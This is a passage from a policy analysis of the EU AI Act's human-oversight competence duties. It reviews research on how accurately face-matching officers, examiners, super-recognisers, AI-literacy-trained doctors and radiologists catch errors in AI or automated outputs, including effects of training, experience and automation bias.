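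The fourth course took three days and introduced 32 British police officers and civilian staff to the method that forensic specialists use. The trainees improved a little on a standard test with clear photographs, reaching 93%, and on another test with high-quality images. The course made no difference on the test most like their own work, which paired a clear picture, such as a mugshot, with a poor one, such as a CCTV still. Afterwards the trainees scored 72% on this test and a control group of students scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that the poor images may not contain enough detail for a feature-by-feature comparison to help.

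After the half-day course, 93% of the trainees believed it had made them more accurate. In the control group, who had taken a course in conflict resolution, 31% believed the same of theirs. An employer that judged the half-day course by its feedback forms would have thought it a success. But the course might have made staff more dangerous as reviewers, because people who wrongly believe they have become good at a task have less reason to hesitate over a doubtful match.

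The failure of these courses is a reason not to accept a certificate as proof of competence, even when it is in the right subject. It does not support the literacy reading of the competence duty, because the courses taught the task itself and did not cover AI in general. The Act mentions "competence" and "training" separately, and the distinction matters in practice here because a reviewer can have all the usual training and still perform no better than a student.

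### Years in the job

Years of practice, like training courses, do not guarantee accurate face matching. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers at the Sydney passport office who had averaged more than eight years in the role. In one test, students came to the officers' desks and presented a card that brought up a photo of either the student or someone else on the officer's laptop. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the student.

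No AI was involved, and the conditions were easier than in real passport checks. The photos were a few days old, whereas a passport photo can be ten years old. The researchers also had to pick each impostor's photo from a small and varied group of students, while a real fraudster can look for a passport whose owner resembles them. On a standard test of face matching, the officers scored 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the tests.

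This is probably because officers rarely find out whether they were right. If an officer turns away a genuine applicant, the applicant will complain, but a successful impostor won't. An officer can make thousands of such decisions without learning anything from them. The definition of domain expertise therefore has to exclude mere years in the job, at least for tasks where mistakes stay hidden.

A second study comes closer to the situation that Article 14(5) covers, because software chose the faces. When someone applies for an Australian passport, a system compares the photo with those of existing passport holders and returns a candidate list of the most similar ones. An officer checks the list for signs that the applicant already holds a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave 24 of these officers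 lists of eight faces drawn from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists contained an older photo of the applicant. The officers, who checked about 60 candidate lists a day at work, got 48.1% of the test lists right, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public.

An officer who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching a single fraud. The scores were low partly because the software works well. A search of a million faces finds strangers who look far more like the applicant than anyone a researcher could find in a small group of students, so a better search can make the reviewer's task harder. The applicants had also aged by several years between photos. Officers may do even worse in real conditions, since by one estimate only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to overlook things they seldom encounter.

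### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at this. Forensic facial examiners, who have had long training and mentoring from senior colleagues, compare faces slowly and in detail, often for criminal investigations or fraud cases. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability, and researchers and some police forces find them by testing. White and colleagues gave the candidate lists to seven examiners from the same passport office. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) later gave the same test to seven super-recognisers in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*.

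| Group | Preparation | Candidate lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | None | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers | Limited training, 8.2 years in the office on average | 48.1% |
| 7 forensic examiners | Long training and mentoring, 4.3 years in the office on average | 69.1% |
| 7 super-recognisers | No special training, selected for high ability | 76% |

The examiners had worked in the office about half as long as the ordinary officers, although two of them had long experience elsewhere. They overlooked the applicant's older photo about as often as everyone else but were much less likely to pick out the wrong person, an advantage that matters for Article 14(5). Each expert group had only seven people, so the percentages are rough, and the gap between examiners and super-recognisers could be due to chance.

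Larger studies have found similar results. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues found that forensic face examiners and superrecognizers did better on a difficult test than both students and fingerprint examiners. Fingerprint examiners are also forensic specialists who compare images for a living, which suggests that the relevant expertise can be narrow. Facial reviewers, whose jobs resemble those of the passport officers, also did better than the students, so not every group of reviewers performs as poorly as the one in Sydney.

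Towler and colleagues' 2023 study also used an international proficiency test with 20 hard comparisons. Scores measured how reliably participants rated same-person pairs as more alike than different-person pairs, and guessing would average 50%. The 16 examiners averaged 91.0%, the 37 super-recognisers 88.0%, and the 106 novices, most of them police officers, 76.2%. Ten face recognition programs averaged 87.6%.

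The two expert groups scored about the same but made different mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of this kind. They answered "inconclusive" in 9.1% of cases, often on the pairs that the super-recognisers got wrong, whereas the super-recognisers almost never gave that answer. Article 14(5) is meant to stop confident false matches, so super-recognisers may be riskier in that role than their overall score suggests. Towler and colleagues would use super-recognisers for quick screening and pass suspected matches to examiners.

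Examiners also need time. In a separate test, they did no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, and did better only when they had thirty. On the proficiency test, they reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes each, compared with about three minutes for the super-recognisers. A deployer that expects an examiner to answer in a couple of seconds will get roughly the accuracy of a student. The support that Article 26(2) requires would therefore have to include time for this kind of expert to compare the faces.

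### What made the difference

Talent may partly explain why examiners succeed when graduates of short courses don't. The passport office had no formal selection process for examiners when White and colleagues tested them, but people who are good at comparing faces may seek out the job and stay in it. However, talent alone does not easily explain why examiners get more information than other people from individual features, or why turning faces upside down harms their accuracy less. The three-day course produced neither of these differences.

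Examiners also get detailed feedback from senior colleagues over a long period, which ordinary officers lack. The short courses gave feedback on only a few exercises. No study has yet followed trainees for years to see how much of the examiners' skill comes from mentoring and how much they had at the start, so a deployer cannot assume that it could train any employee to be an examiner.

The content of the training matters too. In a brief exercise that Towler and others reported in 2021, novices became more accurate after learning to concentrate on the ears and on marks such as scars and moles. These features are useful because they differ greatly between people but change little between photographs of the same person. Many of the professional courses instead taught staff to sort features into categories, such as round or square faces. Two strangers can both have round faces, and the same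 face can look rounder in one photograph than in another. An earlier evaluation had found that training in face shapes did not work. The successful exercise was shorter than any of the failed courses, so length cannot be the only factor.

Even effective training seems to help less than selecting people who are already good at recognising faces. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, evidence from White, Towler and colleagues to a UK parliamentary committee in 2021, reports that the benefits of training in laboratory tests are small compared with those of selection. The ability to recognise faces is stable over time, largely genetic and unrelated to general intelligence, so employers have to test for it rather than rely on candidates' intelligence or qualifications.

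Many organisations could find people skilled at face identification among their existing staff. Passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct on the candidate lists, and in the earlier study some officers scored 100% on a test while others scored below 70%. An agency could raise its accuracy by giving the hardest comparisons to its best performers. It can identify them with a test built from its own work, as *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) did with two sets of 80 passport application photographs.

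Selection fits the wording of Article 26(2) well, since the duty is to assign people who have the necessary competence, however they acquired it. But a super-recogniser with no training would still need to know how the system works and have the authority to reject its matches. Face-matching tests measure only domain expertise, usually without any AI output on the screen.

### When the system gives its answer first

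Seeing a computer's answer changes how people judge faces. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) recruited members of the public online and had them judge 84 pairs of faces without help. The participants then judged another 84 pairs with a computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown under each. The answers came from a real face recognition program. Since it had made no mistakes on these pairs, the researchers added some errors, mostly on the pairs the program had found hardest. They told participants how accurate the computer was and asked them to correct it when it was wrong.

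In the first experiment, the computer was wrong on 2 of the 84 pairs. Participants made about 21 errors on their own and about 14 with the computer's help. They would have made only 2 errors if they had accepted every answer, but they overruled the computer many times when it was right. They were also less likely to judge a pair correctly when the computer gave a wrong answer than when they had no help.

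Carragher and Hancock then varied the conditions, and three of the results bear on what an overseer needs to know:

- Participants who knew the computer's exact accuracy did no better than those who knew only that it was right on "most" trials.
- A similarity score beside each answer, much like the confidence display that a provider might build in, did not improve their accuracy further.
- When the computer made its errors on very easy pairs, which at least 89% of people judge correctly on their own, participants still often failed to correct it.

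An accuracy rate is system-specific knowledge, and a similarity score is meant to help people interpret an output. Participants could not tell from either which answers were wrong. They had to compare the faces themselves, and most people are poor at that. Skill is not enough either. Nearly everyone could judge the easy pairs, but the computer's answer still misled some people, which is automation bias. Participants did not simply obey the computer, though. Their accuracy did not fall when it was right only 55% of the time, even if nobody had told them how inaccurate it was.

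The follow-up study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), tested 160 people with a system that was right on 95% of pairs. They averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system's help, which was still below the system's own accuracy. The system made 2 errors in 40 pairs. Based on the published averages, the average participant corrected roughly 1.1 of those errors but overrode about 2.6 correct answers. That is a catch rate of around 56% and a false-alarm rate of around 7%, close to those of the invented loan overseer who did more harm than good. The catch rate was about eight times the false-alarm rate, far below the 19 times needed to break even with a system that has this error rate.

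Both rates were lower among participants who said beforehand that they trusted the system. These participants improved more overall because they overrode fewer of its correct answers, but they caught 53% of its errors, against 67% for participants who did not trust it. Without the system's answer, both groups judged about 78% of such pairs correctly. A course that only made people warier of the system might therefore make their final decisions worse, although the experiments did not test such a course.

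Thirty-seven of the 160 participants beat the system, and 15 of them got every pair right. The system made only two errors, so luck must explain part of this. Still, participants who at least equalled the system had been better at matching faces on their own (85.7% accuracy, against 79.2% for the rest), and high scorers also tended to trust the system more. Carragher and colleagues conclude that the best reviewers probably need both skill and trust. Participants' confidence in their own ability was unrelated to their accuracy, so they could not identify themselves as good reviewers.

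Two things limit how far these results apply to Article 14(5). The participants were lay people paid a couple of pounds, and nobody has run the same experiments with forensic examiners. The systems were also very accurate, which left little for a human to improve. A live search of a crowd can leave far more to correct. White, Towler and colleagues describe how London's police reported a false-positive rate of 0.1% in trials of live facial recognition, while researchers at the University of Essex reported 80%. The police divided the number of false matches by the number of people who walked past the camera, while the researchers divided it by the number of faces the system flagged. A reviewer sees only the flagged faces, and if four in five of those are wrong, even a mediocre reviewer will prevent many more errors than they cause. Software has improved a great deal since those trials, but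 a deployer still needs to know what share of flagged faces are wrong to judge how good its reviewers must be.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

Article 14(5) relies on two people being safer than one. If each reviewer accepts 14% of wrong matches, as the Sydney officers did with wrong photos, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same wrong match only about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14). But either reviewer can also block a correct match, so if each wrongly rejects 6% of correct matches, the pair will reject nearly 12%.

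But mistakes about faces are not independent, because some strangers look very much alike. For example, 20 of 100 wrong matches might be close lookalikes. If each reviewer accepts a lookalike 70% of the time and never accepts any of the others, each still accepts 14 of the 100 matches, as before. But both reviewers accept about 10 of the same matches, compared with about 2 if their mistakes were independent. Even if the two work separately and never confer, the second will catch few of the first reviewer's errors.

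Carragher and Hancock's materials included one such pair, two different people whom only 33% of participants judged correctly. Two average participants would both have called them the same person about 45% of the time. It is less clear whether most of a system's false matches are of this sort. Carragher and Hancock found that the different-person pairs their program rated as more similar also tended to be harder for people, though the link was weak. Towler and colleagues found the reverse with ten programs in 2023: the more different two people looked to humans, the more alike the programs rated them. If that holds, human reviewers would easily see many of the errors. But Towler and colleagues used only seven pairs of different people, while Carragher and Hancock used more than eighty. The answer may also differ between systems, so deployers would have to look at their own system's false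 matches.

The best evidence for using more than one person comes from the proficiency test. Teams of two to seven people from nineteen forensic laboratories scored 97.4%, compared with 91.0% for individual examiners. Towler and colleagues got similarly high scores by averaging the ratings of two or three experts who had worked alone, and combining human experts with a program usually did better still. However, these people were skilled, and averaging takes account of how unsure each person was, which a rule that asks each person for a yes or no does not. These findings are therefore weak support for pairing two officers who have taken the same half-day course.

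Who the two people are also matters. Two super-recognisers would both tend to say "same person" with great confidence. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agree with each other more than super-recognisers do. Agreement between two examiners is reassuring because they are usually right, but it may also mean that they misjudge the same faces. Pairing a super-recogniser with an examiner would at least combine two different ways of looking. Article 14(5) does not require this mix, and two people with the same weakness would satisfy its requirement to check separately as long as each counts as competent.

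Both reviewers may also share a bias that comes from the system. A request to confirm a match reveals that the system found one, and in Carragher and Hancock's experiment, a wrong answer from the system could mislead people even on easy pairs that they would otherwise have judged correctly. If one of the two reviewers is the operator, as the recital allows, that person may have picked the face from a candidate list and would then be confirming their own choice. A deployer could reduce the problem by mixing the system's matches with pairs known to show different people, so that a request for review no longer implies a match. After a few months, the deployer would also know how many of these seeded errors each reviewer had caught.

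## Doctors trained in AI literacy and given wrong diagnoses

The people who checked faces in these studies had no special training in AI. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The training covered what these models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. A deployer that gave its overseers this training would almost certainly satisfy Article 4.

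Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult ordinary reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations for the same cases with errors inserted into three of the six. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

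Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered a participating doctor's whole reasoning: the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded how often the participating doctors' top diagnosis was right.

| | All advice correct | Wrong advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
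|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (reasoning score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from the researchers' statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw differences. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the difference in reasoning scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

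These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because both groups had correct advice on the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap of 14.4 points in top-choice accuracy came entirely from the other half of the cases, where it was about 29 points. Doctors given a wrong recommendation would then have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. Some of them never looked at the recommendation, so this figure doesn't exactly measure how often doctors caught an error. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

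The top choice of the group with correct advice was still wrong in 9.5% of cases. Assuming the unaltered recommendations always named the right diagnosis, someone who simply accepted ChatGPT's answers would make fewer errors than these doctors unless ChatGPT was wrong more than about 13% of the time. In the trial, half the advice given to one group was wrong, so the doctors' own judgement was valuable. With a system that errs in 5% of cases, doctors who performed at the same rates would be wrong in about 11%.

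### Missing help or misplaced trust

The trial's title attributes the gap to automation bias, but the design allows another explanation. On the three altered cases, one group had a wrong answer available and the other had the right one. If 62% of doctors would have diagnosed those cases correctly without advice, the wrong advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap comes from the help the other group received. If 85% would have diagnosed them correctly, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 23 points. The plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) shows only the two groups, both with ChatGPT, so the trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

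An earlier trial by the same team suggests that the missing help could be large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 licensed doctors, all trained in AI, and 58 completed the study. Half had conventional resources and a language model, and the rest had only conventional resources. Doctors with the model averaged 71.4% on a similar reasoning score, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

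In the wrong-advice trial, the adjusted gap of 14.0 points across six cases corresponds to about 28 points on the three altered ones, almost exactly the benefit doctors got from the model in the earlier trial. So losing good advice could, in principle, explain nearly the whole gap, even if no doctor trusted ChatGPT too much. The comparison is rough because the trials had different doctors and scores were higher in the wrong-advice trial. If that trial's cases were easier, its doctors needed less help, and misplaced trust must explain more of the gap.

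Studies that compare people working with and without AI show that wrong advice can make them less accurate. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly raise it. An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a much simpler task, in which people classified samples by their proportion of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations, people who saw them made errors about a third of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone on the same samples.

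The Lahore result therefore probably reflects both lost help from the AI and misplaced trust in it, in unknown proportions. After 20 hours of AI literacy training, the doctors still missed some errors that they supposedly had the medical knowledge to identify. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether they would have missed more without the course.

### Using good advice and rejecting bad advice

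The doctors in the earlier Lahore trial gained far more from a language model than American doctors had. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with 50 American doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Training could explain the contrast, since a doctor who knows how to question a model may get more out of it. The Americans also had much less to gain, because unaided doctors scored 74% in their trial and 43% in Lahore, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

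The trained doctors also did not make full use of good advice. In the earlier Lahore trial, the model working alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. But the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases. LUMS, the team's university, quotes Qazi as saying that these cases involved "red flags" and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Noticing a red flag in a patient's history takes domain expertise, which a course on language models does not provide.

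For that reason, AI literacy training may help people use good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice. Better prompting is useful in every case, but rejecting a wrong diagnosis requires knowledge of the disease. The two Lahore trials found a large gain when the model was available and a large gap when its advice was wrong. These results fit the idea, but confirming it would take an experiment in which only some participants receive the training.

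### Experiments that vary the teaching

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports such an experiment with 36 Estonian school pupils aged 18 and 19. Nineteen read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then worked through eight maths puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

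| | Read the AI literacy text | Read the short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong answers (catch rate) | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Rejected correct answers (false-alarm rate) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in catch rates could easily be due to chance, but the rise in false alarms was statistically significant. These averages give the pupils a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4 with the literacy text and 0.7 without it. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general but no better at recognising its mistakes. The study was small and the text took about four minutes to read, so the results provide little evidence about a 20-hour course.

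The puzzles also show that rejecting a wrong answer achieves little if the person cannot do the task. Across both groups, pupils rejected 69 of the 144 wrong answers they received, then tried to solve those puzzles themselves and got only 22 right. The puzzles were meant for pupils about five years younger, so they did not require advanced mathematics. A recruiter who rightly distrusts a ranking but cannot judge engineers would be in much the same position.

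A longer and more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and gave pupils practice on tasks unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of these prompts left out important information and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

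The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final marks were slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). The two groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates, so the workshop, unlike Puppart and Aru's text, did not simply make pupils reject more of everything.

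This is the clearest benefit among the recent studies, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The errors were also easier to anticipate than a wrong diagnosis, because a pupil could compare the prompt with the problem sheet and see what was missing. A doctor who reads a plausible but wrong recommendation has no such clue.

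Some older studies found that even a short text can help. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which five minutes of reading about AI made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to ignore correct advice. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who found that participants relied less on an AI's wrong answers after being warned that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. That warning is close to system-specific knowledge, because people can learn from it where to expect errors.

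General calls for scepticism look less promising. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked people to classify images with simulated AI advice that got worse during part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, the sceptical instructions did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

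The wording of a warning may matter too. In another experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when told how often the AI was wrong than when told how often it was right. The two figures contain the same information, so any course or manual that reports a system's accuracy could easily give the error rate instead.

Nobody seems to have randomised AI literacy training among practising professionals and then measured both how often they caught wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. The largest relevant trial, registered as *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), involved 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, some of whom spent four weekly sessions learning a step-by-step method for making decisions. In one test, students who had worked with AI during the course, with or without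 this method, received ten pieces of advice. Some were correct, and others contained factual errors or overlooked a constraint. To pass an item, a student had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a sound judgement and explain it. The registry entry was made after the trial ended in August 2026 but contains no results.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

Other researchers compare how much people already know about AI with how they treat its advice. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) reports an online programming experiment in which participants with higher AI literacy took less advice from the AI. The difference was greatest when the advice was bad, but they also took less of the good advice. They might therefore catch more errors than other people and also raise more false alarms. Whether they would make better overseers would depend on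 how often the system was wrong.

An earlier study of clinicians shows why such findings are hard to interpret. As Puppart and Aru report, Jacobs and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who called themselves "extremely familiar". But departing from the recommendation is only useful when the recommendation is wrong, and clinicians who know about machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as their medical training.

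People who know more about AI can also be worse at judging their own work. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues studied people who completed a task with AI. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

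This correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because people who are confident with technology may learn more about it. Either way, if a deployer's staff volunteer to be overseers because they feel comfortable with AI, many of the volunteers may be too sure of their own answers.

Questionnaires do little to identify the right people either. Clerc and colleagues asked pupils how familiar they were with ChatGPT, its limits and its reliability. The pupils' answers did not predict how well they used the chatbot or what marks they got. The questionnaire had not been validated for that age group, so a better one might predict performance more accurately. Still, the result resembles that of the face-matching experiments, in which participants' confidence in their own ability was unrelated to their accuracy.

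People may also fail to notice when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Compared with students whose accuracy did not change, both groups said the chatbot had influenced them more. They could tell that it had affected their thinking, but apparently not whether it had helped. All the students attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

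### Showing doctors which advice to doubt

The Lahore team next tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All the doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how far to trust it, and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation with a coloured traffic light. These ratings were based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

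Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the training had evidently left room for improvement. The doctors received both cues together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The case-by-case rating seems the more likely cause, because a doctor cannot use an overall accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt, and in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments, knowing the computer's exact accuracy made no difference.

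Those experiments also tested a score for each case, which did not help, but the score came from the same program as the answer, while the traffic light came from other models, whose answers can differ from ChatGPT's. The light probably works especially well for errors that researchers have inserted by hand, because nothing would lead the other models to the same mistake. If ChatGPT misreads a case and the other models would misread it the same way, the light may well be green, and the doctor will need enough medical knowledge to disagree with all of them.

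## Radiologists of different experience reading mammograms with wrong AI suggestions

The Lahore doctors had all taken an AI literacy course, and their trials did not compare beginners with specialists. Radiology is better suited to testing how far medical skill protects people from wrong advice, because researchers can show the same images to novices and to people with a decade of experience reading such images. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which low categories mean harmless findings and high ones suggest cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested.

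The researchers simulated the AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group.

| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | All 40 test mammograms |
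|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column follows from the two before it, if both describe the 40 test mammograms.

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have no reason to prefer a radiologist with eleven years' experience to one with five months'. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The difference is good evidence for the domain reading of the competence duty, because deployers need overseers for the cases where the AI is wrong.

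Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% of the test mammograms correctly. The most experienced radiologists did only slightly better than that, and the other two groups did worse. One reason is that all three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. Some of these rejections may have been harmless, because a neighbouring category can lead to the same treatment. A radiologist could also notice that a suggestion was wrong but choose another wrong category, so the radiologists may have noticed more errors than they corrected.

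The beginners rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own ability at two out of ten. They were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could send a healthy woman for further tests. People who think so little of their own judgement will rarely overrule a machine, even if their employer has given them the authority to.

### What a simulated system leaves out

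A hospital cannot use these percentages to predict how many AI errors its own radiologists will miss. In a review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate may have made the radiologists more cautious, and the lack of consequences may have made them careless, so it is hard to say whether the results overstate or understate how many errors radiologists would miss in practice. A real system also makes its mistakes on particular kinds of image, which may be harder or easier to judge than the ones the researchers picked.

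Like the Lahore trial, the study by Dratsch and colleagues did not include mammogram readings without AI suggestions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lack of a helpful suggestion and some from misplaced trust in a wrong one. Two small studies did include unaided readings.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Without the AI, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers each called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false marks, this fell to 7 of 30 for the inexperienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones. The two groups seem to have been equally good at reading these scans unaided and to have differed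 only when the AI was wrong. With so few readers this could be chance, but a test of unaided skill might not show whether an overseer can reject a wrong AI suggestion.

The other study is less reassuring about experienced readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI had left these cancers unmarked but had suggested nothing false. A lack of help cannot explain the drop, because the readers found more of the cancers without the AI.

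### Trainees and wrong risk estimates

A simulation with radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, found a much sharper divide. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented breast imaging cases that ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The residents recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

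| Correct recommendations | Suitable risk estimate | Wrong risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents (years 1–3), all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (years 4–5), all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancer cases only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, cancer cases only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, although they had far less experience than the veterans in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who were misled more than half the time. The task probably explains this. The residents read written reports in which someone had already found and described the abnormality, which takes a different skill from finding a faint abnormality in an image that the AI has called normal. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a resident who knew what the described findings meant could see that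 a very low risk did not fit them. The advanced residents did see this, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was one out of five, compared with three out of five among the early-stage residents.

The study had only ten residents at each level. Its patients were invented and had no biopsy results, so the correct answers were the joint opinion of two radiologists. All the advanced residents had also completed a rotation in breast radiology, so a hospital cannot tell from this study whether the extra years or the rotation protected them. The rotation would be much quicker to arrange. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues doubt that training level alone is a sufficient safeguard.

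### Years of experience and the benefit from AI

The largest of these studies seems to contradict the others. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a real AI model. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, from 0 to 100. Their error was the distance between their estimate and a reference probability, and their benefit from AI was how much it reduced that error.

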